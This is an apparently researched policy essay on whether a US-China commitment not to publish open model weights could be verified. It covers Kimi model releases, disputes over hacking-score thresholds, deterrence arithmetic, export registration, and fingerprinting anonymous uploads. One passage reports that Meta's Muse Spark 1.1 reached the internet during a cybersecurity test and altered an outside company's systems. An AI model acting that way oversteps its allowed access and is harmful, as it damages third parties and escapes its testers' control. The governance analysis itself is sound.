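Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* repeated the company's statement that the weights would follow soon. A third-party page, hfviewer's *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026), showed a live countdown to midnight UTC on the 27th. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that the weights then appeared as promised on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The asterisk refers to a restrictive licence, but that licence, which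 Moonshot AI (2026) issued in its own name, gives permission to "any person" who obtains a copy.

The next model followed the same pattern. On 23 October, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was available through the company's own apps, and said the weights would be out by 4 November. The company posted them on time under its own account, on a page titled *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release the following day. A rival government would have had twelve days' notice from public sources alone.

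Companies like Moonshot advertise to attract users, and it works. Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* cites a Mozilla report that found seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight. There may also be few places to watch. Tech Policy Press' *US government's AI risk review should apply to open weight models* argues that people who wanted a dangerous open model would have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from a large cloud company.

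All of these were lawful releases by a company that wanted attention, so they are weak evidence about what a rule-breaker would do. Someone who expected punishment would pick a quieter site and might hide their name. Loke and Casper (2026), two AI governance researchers, write in The Wire China that the channels through which open models cross borders are decentralised and often impossible to monitor. China bans Hugging Face, yet 41 percent of the models people download from it come from Chinese companies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that researchers struggle to track where published models spread and who uses them.

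A monitor of a release promise has an easier job than those researchers, because one public copy is enough to show a breach. A copy will turn up if thousands of people are using the model, but it might not if only a few dozen are passing it around. In that case, it is also unclear whether anyone has "published" the model.

### Watching needs no inspectors

In arms-control treaties, "national technical means" are the methods a state can use to monitor others by itself, such as satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had each side rely on these means and promise not to interfere with the other's. Scher and colleagues borrowed that language for their draft treaty on training, but they concluded that these means would miss some dangerous violations, so they added protection and asylum for whistleblowers.

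A state could monitor public releases itself, with a small office of people who read websites. The International Atomic Energy Agency does similar work for nuclear safeguards, systematically collecting and analysing published scientific literature. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks the same practice would carry over to AI research, though he expects it to work only against people who aren't hiding. Baker and colleagues rank open-source information, along with satellite pictures, among the less robust supplements to their six layers of verification, but they were looking for hidden computing, where public information helps little. It is more useful for checking a release promise, because a public release itself creates public information.

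A monitor who reads a public page learns only what the publisher has already told everyone, so this barely raises the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found behind many failed negotiations. Britain could have signed a promise that could be checked this way in the 1930s without revealing how poorly armed it was.

If both sides keep the promise, the monitors' only evidence is a record of searches that found nothing. That record is convincing evidence that there was no big, advertised release, but much less so for an obscure upload.

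### What a published file can prove

Loke and Casper make the best-known argument for verifying open models, which is easy to misread as support for a ban on publishing them. They write that researchers anywhere can inspect an open-weight model, evaluate it and check whether it complies with standards. With closed models, outsiders have to trust the company or build special facilities. Loke and Casper think this "ease of verifiability" makes open models an unusually good place for Washington and Beijing to start cooperating, given how much the two distrust each other. They propose a joint technical working group that would lead first to shared standards for high-risk open models, and perhaps later to red lines.

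Loke and Casper discuss whether a published model meets a standard, which is a different question from whether anyone has published a model. Their method needs a published file to test, whereas under a non-release commitment there should be no such file. They also want to keep a thriving open-model ecosystem, and their method depends on one. Their work applies to a non-release commitment only in that, if somebody breaks it, the evidence is complete and neither government can keep it secret.

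Government testers already use publicly released weights. NIST, the US standards agency, has published scores for an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, alongside scores for other models. Agarwal (2026), of the small auditing firm Anzen Research, was able to test K3's official weights on another company's servers, without any filter from Moonshot.

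Not everyone has the hardware to run a large model after its release. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*, a report for the Chinese site IT Home, gives the size of the K3.1 Pro files as about 5.6 terabytes in full precision and 1.4 terabytes in a compressed form. Just holding the compressed version in memory takes 18 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, two more than the draft treaty on training would let anyone keep undeclared. Governments, universities and cloud customers can still do this, and a dispute between two states doesn't require anyone else to.

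Releasing a model's weights also lets outsiders test only the version that was released. Moonshot says that a version of K3.1 Pro with no hacking material removed scored 90.5 percent on a test of breaking into software, and that the released version scored 81 percent. Outsiders have been able to check the 81 percent score since 4 November. They can't check the 90.5 percent score because Moonshot never published that version, so they still have to take the company's word for the size of the reduction.

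### Whether open models belong in the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander wrote a month after Loke and Casper and reach nearly the opposite conclusion about what the two governments should discuss. They think joint work on making open models more secure would be sensible, since nobody has solved that problem. But they don't want the governments to discuss policy on open models, chip export controls, or Chinese access to American models. They expect China to see any pressure there as an attempt to hold back its industry, and they specifically rule out a trade in which China would restrict its open models in return for better American chips. They think limits on release might come up eventually, but only after a long period of building trust.

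China would give up more than the United States. The strongest American models are already closed, so a promise not to publish weights would restrict American companies little, while the same promise would forbid what China's leading companies do as a strategy. The day after Moonshot announced K3, Xi told a conference in Shanghai to "encourage open-source", another article in The Wire China reported. Washington would also contradict itself, since the administration's action plan says open models have "geostrategic value".

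None of this makes a release harder to see, but it does affect how much checking either side would accept. If Beijing thinks the promise is really about market share, it will suspect the motives behind every question about whether the promise covers a particular Chinese model.

The positions seem to be shifting, however. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* reports that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to stay closed. The Wire China article that reports Xi's praise for open source also reports his warning about how fast AI is advancing. The Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A high enough threshold might therefore forbid only releases that Chinese companies and officials are already reluctant to make or allow. MacCarthy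 and Schonander's objection applies much more strongly to a low threshold.

### Deciding what is above the line

The fourth premise, that publishing looks different from permitted work, holds for the act of publishing itself. A chip doing forbidden training can look like a chip answering customers, but a file is either available for download or it isn't. However, publishing models is a normal activity, and the promise would forbid it only above a threshold, so everyone may see a release and still disagree about whether it was a breach. The 1963 test ban had no such threshold for nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, so confirming that one had occurred was enough to establish a breach.

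K3.1 Pro shows how that would go. Moonshot made it by giving K3 a great deal of additional training, and noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. This was unintended. The skill came from security-related text in the general training data and from security exercises that Moonshot rewarded the model for completing. The company removed both from the version it meant to publish and kept the ordinary coding work. Maier (2026) closely examines the company's account in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

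Moonshot measured the result with its own test. The model gets the source code of a real program such as the Linux kernel, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and the compiled program with its usual defences switched on. It has to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The unfiltered version succeeded in 90.5 percent of tasks within three attempts, and the released version in 81 percent. On the same test, K3 had scored 33.3 percent and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, 85.7 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

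Moonshot explained its decision with its own rule, which is that it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot says K3.1 Pro meets this rule because it is still behind closed models that have been publicly available for at least three months, but other reasonable rules give different answers.

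| Possible line | Where the released K3.1 Pro falls |
|---|---|
| 50 percent on Moonshot's hacking test | Above |
| 85 percent on the same test | Below, while DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is above |
| Stronger at hacking than any model already open | Below, if Moonshot's score for V4.1-Flash is right |
| As strong at hacking as closed models released three months earlier | Below, by Moonshot's account |
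| A fixed amount of training compute | Unknown, since the announcement gave no compute figure |

The relative rules move with the strongest closed models, so a few months after American companies release something better, they'll allow what they forbid today. That may suit a developer, but it wouldn't suit a government worried about what the model can do to a power grid.

### Different tests, different verdicts

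Agreeing on a test and a score would remove some of the argument, but negotiators would have to settle each detail that affects the score.

The number of attempts allowed also affects the score. If a model solves a task on each try with probability p, independently of earlier tries, it solves it within three tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)³. This equals 81 percent when p is about 43 percent. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which puts the average single-try success rate somewhere between 43 and 81 percent. The same model's score could therefore drop by up to 38 points if the examiners allowed one attempt instead of three, while removing the hacking data lowered it by 9.5 points.

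The choice of which skill to measure matters as much. At release, K3 scored close to leading American models on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. But in a joint assessment by British and American government testers, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks. That was the best result for an open model but far behind the American leaders, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A threshold on general ability might therefore have covered K3 while a threshold on hacking did not. ExploitBench also records how many milestones a model reaches on the way to a working attack, so a government could choose that number instead if it better supported its case.

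Test results can also depend on how the model is set up. Agarwal tested K3 in two configurations: through Moonshot's own service, with extended reasoning on and the company's filter active, and from the published weights, with reasoning off and no filter. The results differed enough that he concluded single scores are "not stable enough for policy use". His audit is small and changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered most. Under a treaty, each side would pick the configuration that favoured its case. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge researcher whom Hall interviewed, thinks much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which lets it use files and run code on its own. A test protocol would have to specify that software too, and keep that specification up to date.

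Even an agreed protocol would not show that the number itself was right, and this is a weakness of both the promise and a training limit.

### Who decides, and when

Someone has to give the verdict, preferably before the weights are public, because nobody can recall them afterwards. For K3.1 Pro, the developer gave it, using a test that outsiders could not run on the files until they were published. US government testers could have given a second opinion, as they did on K3, but they could not block the release. The US testing framework is voluntary and built for closed models, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly places no restriction on open models after release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in the article, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

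These companies release models in a way that leaves time for an outside check. The British and American results for K3 appeared on 23 July, four days before the announced date for the weights. Customers could use K3.1 Pro for twelve days before anyone could download it. A treaty could require companies to offer a model as a service first, give the other side's testers a fixed period to examine it, and publish the weights only if nobody objects.

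That would work only if the hosted model were the same as the file, and a developer could easily add filters to the service or serve a weaker version. Testers could compare the two after publication and prove the deception, but by then the weights would be out. To be sure beforehand, they would need to handle the private file, which would again raise the problem of access to secrets. The problem would be milder than with training, though, because inspectors would have no reason to search a country's data centres. Only a developer who wanted to publish a model near the line would have to submit it, and any developer who found that too intrusive could keep the weights private and stay within the promise.

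### Models that improve after release

A verdict given on the day of release may not last. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any safeguard in an open model, so a developer can at best make that burdensome. Removing dangerous material from the training data is among the more promising ways to do so. In some experiments, filtering out whole scientific fields sharply reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, and in one study the filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used to train the model. Another attempt, on OpenAI's gpt-oss, didn't work. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering would work for hacking, because attacking and defending software require so much of the same knowledge. Moonshot's 9.5 points are consistent with that doubt.

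The Kimi models are a more worrying example. K3's weights had been public since July, and K3 scored 33.3 percent on Moonshot's hacking test. Three months later the company had trained the same base model to score 81 percent, or 90.5 percent without the filtering. Few others could match Moonshot's resources, which included the original team, a great deal of computing power and hundreds of kinds of training task. But a government that had approved K3's release in July based on its score would have approved the release of weights that could be trained to score more than twice as high.

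It is also unclear who would have broken the promise. If a company in a third country downloads a permitted Chinese model, trains it past the threshold and publishes the result, nobody has published a forbidden model from Chinese territory. A threshold could instead apply to the score a model reaches after deliberate tampering, though Casper and colleagues list testing models this way as an open problem. Negotiators would then have to agree on how much tampering to assume, which means guessing a future attacker's budget.

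### Weights that change hands in private

This promise covers only public releases. A developer could give the weights to an allied government, its own country's armed forces or a favoured firm without breaking the promise, and outsiders would have nothing to look for. The compressed version of K3.1 Pro fits on a single disk and would take about 19 minutes to send over an ordinary 10-gigabit link.

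Sharing within a chosen group already happens openly. When Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release its Mythos model to the public because of what it could do to software, it gave a group of organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. MacCarthy and Schonander count 150 participants in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic didn't publish the weights, so a treaty in the form above would not have covered the programme, even if Anthropic had given all 150 participants a copy of them. We know about Glasswing because Anthropic announced it, and a defence ministry would not be so open.

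The clause would have to define "publish" with this in mind. One workable definition is making the weights available to people the developer hasn't identified and approved. That would cover Moonshot's licence to "any person", but not a developer who gave the weights to a thousand registered customers under a confidentiality agreement, even though a thousand copies are much more likely to leak than one.

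Banning private transfers would need very different monitoring. Of the ways Scher and Thiergart consider to track every copy of a model in use, the most promising is to combine strong security that stops the weights leaving a data centre with close monitoring of the centre itself. This is more than a training limit requires, because a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, long enough for random checks to detect it, while copying the weights takes minutes and is hard to notice among a data centre's other traffic.

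Someone might still reveal a transfer, since staff at both ends must know about it. Scher lists whistleblowers first among ways to find secret projects, and suggests copying the US financial regulator's scheme, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Such rewards might persuade employees of a company selling weights to a customer, but they seem less likely to persuade members of an army unit who regard the transfer as their duty.

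### Spreading the capability without the weights

A developer can also offer most of a model's capabilities without releasing its weights. K3.1 Pro was available through Moonshot's apps and API from the first day, and GLM-5.3 was available for independent testing at 68 cents a task while the release of its weights was delayed. A company that hosts a model can still monitor its customers and cut them off, but it chooses whether to do so. The British and American testers found that K3 helped with developing exploits and with offensive operations, and its safeguards didn't block either.

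Developers also publish their training methods. Along with K3's weights, Moonshot released a technical report and parts of its infrastructure, including code for communication between chips and tools for running AI agents at scale. It claims that its new design gets about 2.5 times as much out of the same computing. If that holds for other developers, a model that would have taken 10^26 FLOP to train would need 4 × 10^25. Moonshot described how it collected its datasets but didn't release them, so, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out, nobody could reproduce the model from scratch. Still, a company with its own data and chips could learn a lot from the rest. If Moonshot had published all of this but withheld the weights, it would have fully complied with the promise.

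Recipes are hard to hold back because many of them take little computing power to develop. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to work out about half of the innovations behind the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. His catalogue includes measures to stop the spread of capable models, algorithms and data, but he says they are not verification in the traditional sense.

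The remaining route is distillation, in which a model is trained on another model's answers, possibly without the consent of the stronger model's developer. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why K3 is near the American models in general but far behind them in building attacks. A distilled model would tend to turn out like that if the model it learned from refused to answer questions about hacking. This is a conjecture, but if it is even partly right, American companies that never published their weights have still contributed to one of the strongest open models in the world, and a non-release commitment would not have prevented this.

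### How much of the ease comes from the wording

Negotiators could widen the promise to close these gaps, and the cost of doing so shows how much the narrow wording is contributing.

Adding recipes to the promise would keep monitoring easy in one respect, since papers and code are as public as weights. The difficulty would be telling forbidden publications from the thousands of permitted ones, which is rarely a problem for a complete model with a name and a download page. If the promise covered hosted access, monitors could sign up for any public service and test it, but they could not sign up for a service that a company runs for its own government. A ban on private transfers would require guarding every copy of the weights. A ban on distillation would require watching what developers train on, which would make it a limit on training. With each addition, monitors would rely less on public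 information and more on access to data centres.

The four premises hold up well when a company advertises a release under its own name and the model is clearly above the threshold. Such a breach is easy to see partly because a public file is itself evidence of the release, in a way that a training run is not evidence of training. It is also easy to see because the promise leaves out everything that happens in private. Even within this narrow promise, the threshold causes trouble, as the case of K3.1 Pro shows.

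Whether that is a serious defect depends on what the two governments want. Bessent said in May that the aim was to keep powerful models out of the hands of nonstate actors. Public release is the most direct way for model weights to reach criminals and terrorists, while a private transfer between two militaries would not reach them unless the weights leaked. A narrow promise would therefore serve much of that aim, and its main gap would be hosted access. If either government instead wants to hold back the other's military or industry, the promise would do almost nothing to help, even if compliance could be checked reliably.

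## Detection that comes only after the weights are public

A monitor who finds a forbidden model on a download page has excellent evidence of a breach but usually no way to undo it. Governments want monitors to warn them in time to prevent harm, and to tell them about harm that has already happened so that they can punish someone or limit the damage. Monitors of a training limit can sometimes give an early warning, but monitors of a non-release commitment can mostly only report the harm afterward, because the upload is both the breach and the harm.

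### Why nobody can take an upload back

A company that hosts a model on its own servers can switch it off. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The same order would not stop people from using a model they had already downloaded. Khawam concludes that export controls have to apply before a model's weights are published.

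Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that a downloaded model has no "kill switch". According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, the developer also can no longer watch for misuse, ban a user or repair a weak safeguard, and people can pass copies on and run them where nobody is monitoring them.

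Published weights travel around the world "in minutes", according to Tony Peng, a journalist quoted by Tech Policy Press, though the largest models take longer. The compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes about three hours to download over a one-gigabit line. Even if a website removed the file within a day of a complaint, anyone with such a line would have had time to copy it several times, and a single copy on a server in a third country would be enough to start distributing it again.

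Mark MacCarthy, who wrote the Tech Policy Press article, thinks people give up on bans too quickly. Governments can order model-sharing sites and cloud companies to drop a dangerous model, and he expects ordinary businesses would then find it about as attractive as anything else on the dark web. That is plausible, but a ban would inconvenience criminal groups least. MacCarthy accepts that US law cannot easily reach offshore servers and customers, and wants China's help in reaching them. If both governments acted together, they could reduce the number of people who use a leaked model, but not to zero.

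### The warning a training run can give

A large training run lasts long enough to interrupt. With one random check a day, monitors would more often than not catch a run of 10^26 FLOP before it was a quarter complete, which takes about a week on 100,000 H100 chips and about ten weeks on 10,000. The host government can then cut the power, leaving the developer with an unfinished model.

A small training run may finish in days, after which the developer can copy the weights, so detecting a training violation late, like detecting a release late, serves only as a warning. The situation is still better than after an upload, because one owner has the weights and criminals do not.

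Whether detection after a release passes the Baker-Nitze test depends on what counts as a timely response. Defenders can no longer prevent the weights from spreading, but they can still patch software, watch for new kinds of attack and restrict access to dangerous materials. Prompt detection gives them more time to do so.

### When a penalty deters

Since monitors cannot stop a release, a non-release commitment depends on deterrence: whoever might break it has to expect to lose by doing so. A simple condition for this is

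d × a × S > G

Here d is the chance that the other side detects the breach, and a is the chance that it can then establish who is responsible. S is the penalty, and G is what the breach is worth to the state that commits it. The two chances are multiplied because the penalty applies only if detection and attribution both succeed. The table applies the condition to three cases, using illustrative numbers. The last column assumes that G is 10.

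| Breach | d | a | d × a | Penalty needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden training run | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.57 | More than 17.5 |
| Open release under the developer's name | 1 | 1 | 1 | More than 10 |
| Anonymous upload | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | More than 25 |

In the first case, monitors miss four in ten training runs, but the runs they find are in buildings on some state's territory, so it is nearly certain who is responsible. An open release is easier to deter than the other two cases. An anonymous upload is as visible as an open release, but deterring it takes the largest penalty of the three because the victim often does not know whom to punish.

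Someone who means to break the promise can upload the weights anonymously instead of releasing them openly, so the product of 1 mostly describes people who do not intend to hide. For a deliberate breach, the relevant figure is closer to 0.4. To make an anonymous upload as easy to deter as the hidden run, investigators would have to raise a from 0.4 to 0.57 by getting better at tracing files to their developers. Better monitoring of websites would not help, since d is already 1.

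But hiding can reduce the gain from a release. A company publishes weights to win users and a reputation, and an anonymous upload wins it neither. If anonymity halves the gain, G falls to 5 and a penalty of 12.5 is enough. A government that only wants the model to be public loses nothing by hiding, so the penalty must still be 25. Anonymous uploads are therefore a bigger worry when the motive is political than when it is commercial.

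**Counting the warning.** The condition treats every detection alike, which is unfair to the training limit. If monitors catch a run early enough to stop it, the state pays the penalty and also loses the model. Let e be the chance of that. The state then keeps its gain only with probability 1 − e, and the condition becomes

d × a × S > (1 − e) × G

Suppose monitors catch two thirds of the detected runs in time, so e is 0.4. The penalty needed to deter a hidden run then drops from 17.5 to about 10.5, close to the figure for an open release. If they catch every detected run in time, e is 0.6 and a penalty of about 7 is enough. For an upload, e is zero unless someone intervenes before the file is public. On these numbers, a training limit with good, fast monitoring can be easier to enforce by threat of penalty than a promise not to release weights, even though everyone sees when that promise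 is broken.

### What the condition leaves out

The formula assumes a state that weighs its gain against the expected penalty and can be deterred by a larger one. This may not hold for a state that wants one irreversible effect. Its leaders might think a rival is about to gain a lasting lead, and that publishing a strong model would let everyone else catch up or ruin the business of the rival's companies. A later penalty would not undo that effect, and a penalty can only be so severe without risking war. If G is above that limit, the state will release the weights even when detection and attribution are both certain, so better monitoring would not prevent the breach.

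The formula also works only if whoever gains from the breach is punished for it. When a laboratory publishes on its own initiative, the company gains users and attention while its government faces the sanctions. The company will hold back only if its own government threatens to punish it, and whether a rival can hold that government responsible depends on the law of state responsibility as much as on monitoring. The formula fits a careless leak even less well, because nobody chose to leak. Penalties can then work only by making governments and companies protect the files better beforehand.

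S is also the hardest of the four terms to make believable. In most arms control, the natural penalty is to stop complying. Here, a government that responded to a forbidden release by letting its own companies publish would add to the harm the treaty was meant to prevent. The threat is even less believable from Washington, because the best American models are closed and their owners do not want to publish them. Hedlin argues that the two governments could agree on mutual standards more easily if both countries had frontier open models, because their commitments would then be comparable. He wants the United States to spend tens of billions of federal dollars building such models. This might make the bargain fairer, but it would also increase the number of models that somebody could release.

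A penalty from outside the agreement would avoid the problem. MacCarthy proposes making access to the American market conditional on following US safety rules for every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic. Washington could carry out that threat without publishing any weights, and it would hurt Chinese companies. But Washington already restricts much technology trade with China for other reasons, and restrictions already in force do not deter a release.

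### Signs before a release

Deterrence would matter less if outsiders could tell a release was coming. Developers who publish lawfully leave plenty of signs, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. AISI's July report, written before K3's weights were out, gave the expected release date and included plans for a full comparison afterward.

An American example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which was available through an API (a paid connection for other companies' software) from 9 July 2026. On 5 August Meta disclosed that, during a cybersecurity test, the model had reached the internet because of a testing contractor's mistake and altered an outside company's systems. A week later Tech Policy Press reported that Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. A foreign government reading the news would have known of the plan and had both a closely related model to examine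 and a reason to examine it carefully.

Pre-release testing could give more reliable notice, because a government that tests a model learns that it exists. An American executive order of June 2026 provides for government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House showed the main AI companies its testing framework, and 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, says that the framework excludes American open-weight models. Developers are to submit only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and submission is voluntary. The White House does not intend to publish the text. Officials may include open models later if those models' abilities increase sharply.

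MacCarthy traces the exclusion to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association against proposed export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. He thinks they overshot. The result is odd from the standpoint of a non-release commitment, because American officials can examine models in advance if the company could later withdraw them, but models that nobody can recall are released without that examination.

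A treaty threshold concerns what a model can do, and a test can measure that with the safeguards removed. The usual argument against testing open models is that anyone can strip out their safeguards, sometimes in minutes. That is a reasonable objection to testing the safeguards, but it doesn't apply to testing capabilities. In July, Anthropic called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and said the testing would have to be global and include China. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so its competitors have reason to be suspicious, but it also said in the same statement that it has never advocated a ban on open ones.

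### What China asks of open-source exports

China has gone further towards a system that could give notice. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the national list of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. The commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026) invited comments until 15 November. From the day of publication until the final list takes effect, it also requires companies to register before they export any listed technology, and to register exports they have begun but not finished. The form asks for the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price.

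According to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview with the commerce ministry's spokesperson, the draft would give open-source exports automatic licences, so that a company could in effect report and export at once. Technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers falls outside the controls. Installing a restricted model on machines abroad would count as an export, but serving foreign customers through an API or an app would not. The stricter parts of the draft would ban exporting technology for AI-driven creation of malicious code and restrict exporting technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws.

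*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports the thresholds for large models, as described by a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV: training compute above 10^26 FLOP, more than 2 trillion parameters (weights), or capability among the top ten in the world. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, exceeds the second threshold. The top-ten threshold would move whenever somebody released a better model, so a company could meet it one month and not the next.

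The same account said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration, which AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) describes as state approval. The Chinese financial news service 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covers some recently released models and some that it is about to release. So Chinese officials had a record of models that the public could not yet download.

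The US government would gain little from this registration system as things stand. The records go to Chinese ministries, which have no duty to share them. An automatic licence involves no waiting period, so a company could register and publish on the same day. Exporters judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The form also has a space for the recipient, which suits a sale better than a file that anyone may download.

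But Beijing could adapt the same system to a treaty with few changes. It would refuse licences for models above the agreed line, add a waiting period and pass the relevant entries to the other side. It has at least considered stricter controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities held talks in July with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. A shared register would also help after an upload. Any unregistered model above the line would be an apparent breach, and a government that had registered a model could not plausibly deny knowing about it.

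None of these signs would precede a secret breach. A thief wouldn't announce a release date or file a form, and a government planning an anonymous upload would keep the model out of its own register. The best hope of a warning is that the victim of a theft notices it before the thief publishes the weights. The incident channel that the two governments agreed to open in September could carry that warning, if the company was willing to report the theft to its own government and that government was willing to tell a rival.

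### What a few months are worth

If a release eventually happens anyway, whether by treaty, by leak or by a company in a third country, the benefit of the promise is the delay. AISI's July estimate helps show how much that delay matters, at least for hacking. AISI tested open models against closed ones on 70 tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or taking apart a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

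AISI also ran the models in a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from just under seven months earlier. AISI trusts this comparison less because it has fewer such simulations than individual tasks. Together, the results put open models four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data on general ability and put the gap at four to eight months.

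AISI calls the gap preparation time, because defenders who can use the best closed models have those months to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. A promise that held back every open release for three months would extend the gap from 4–7 months to 7–10, roughly what defenders had in 2025. After an unauthorised upload one month into the delay, defenders would lose the other two months. The time lost is a measure of the harm from a breach, and so of the penalty a government could reasonably demand. The harm would be greater for a model far ahead of anything already open than for one that a lawful release was about to match.

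AISI may have slightly overestimated the gap because it did not try hard to get the best out of the open models. It also says the estimate does not predict how quickly open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. The extra months would be worth less to Beijing than to Washington because they help defenders who can use the strongest closed models. Those models are American, and Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos had no Chinese participants.

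A figure for hacking also doesn't apply to other dangers. A company can often patch a software flaw within days of learning about it. Anthropic worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while building a defence would take years even if all went well. Three extra months would cover only a small part of the time defenders need against that threat.

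## Tracing an anonymous upload to a developer

When a model appears online anonymously, investigators must establish which model it is, who trained it, and who uploaded it before anyone can fairly be penalized. The developer and the uploader may be different parties in different countries. In the deterrence condition, *a* is the probability of getting all three answers right. Most of the research concerns who trained a model.

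### LLaMA and Miqu

On 3 March 2023 someone posted a link to LLaMA, Meta's language model, on the anonymous message board 4chan. Meta had announced the model a week earlier and was giving the weights to researchers who applied for them. Researchers with approved copies could compare the files to confirm that the model was Meta's. The uploader could have been any of those researchers or anyone they had shared the files with. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get round its approval process, but it never publicly named the uploader.

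Miqu appeared on Hugging Face in late January 2024, though no company had announced a model of that name. Users noticed that it closely resembled the models of Mistral, a French developer, and some suspected Mistral of leaking it on purpose. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. He said Miqu was an old model Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2. He didn't demand that Hugging Face remove it, but left a comment suggesting the uploader might consider giving credit.

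Miqu descended from Llama 2, a model made by the American company Meta. The French company Mistral had trained it further, and says a customer's employee uploaded it. Comparing Miqu with every public model of the time would have pointed to Meta, which had nothing to do with the leak. Outsiders have since confirmed the descent from Llama 2 by examining the weights, but they have only Mistral's word for who uploaded the model.

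### Architecture and tokeniser

A published model has to come with its architecture, meaning how many layers it has, how large they are and how they connect, because nobody could run it otherwise. It usually also comes with a tokeniser, the fixed table that splits text into the tokens the model works on. Investigators can compare both with those of known models in minutes. A match in either proves little alone, because developers reuse each other's published designs. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) covers 21 public models that share the architecture of Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama but descend from six models that different developers trained from scratch.

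The tokeniser was more revealing for Ox Alpha, which appeared on the marketplace OpenRouter on 20 August 2026 and was free for a week. 李's *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude* describes how Ben Davis, an independent researcher, sent 25 different prompts to Ox Alpha and to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and compared the number of tokens each service counted. The counts always differed by the same 75 tokens, which came from some hidden wrapper. Different tokenisers split the same text differently, so the two models very probably shared a vocabulary.

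Davis's best evidence was the number of tokens used for video. Four test clips used exactly as many tokens on Ox Alpha as on Z.ai's GLM-5V-Turbo, while the counts differed on Xiaomi's MiMo v2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. They also differed on GLM-4.6V, another Z.ai model, so a mismatch with one of a company's models doesn't rule out the company. Like GLM-5V, Ox Alpha didn't accept audio, and it used emoji about as often as GLM and Qwen models. On 21 August Davis was 99 percent sure that Z.ai had made it.

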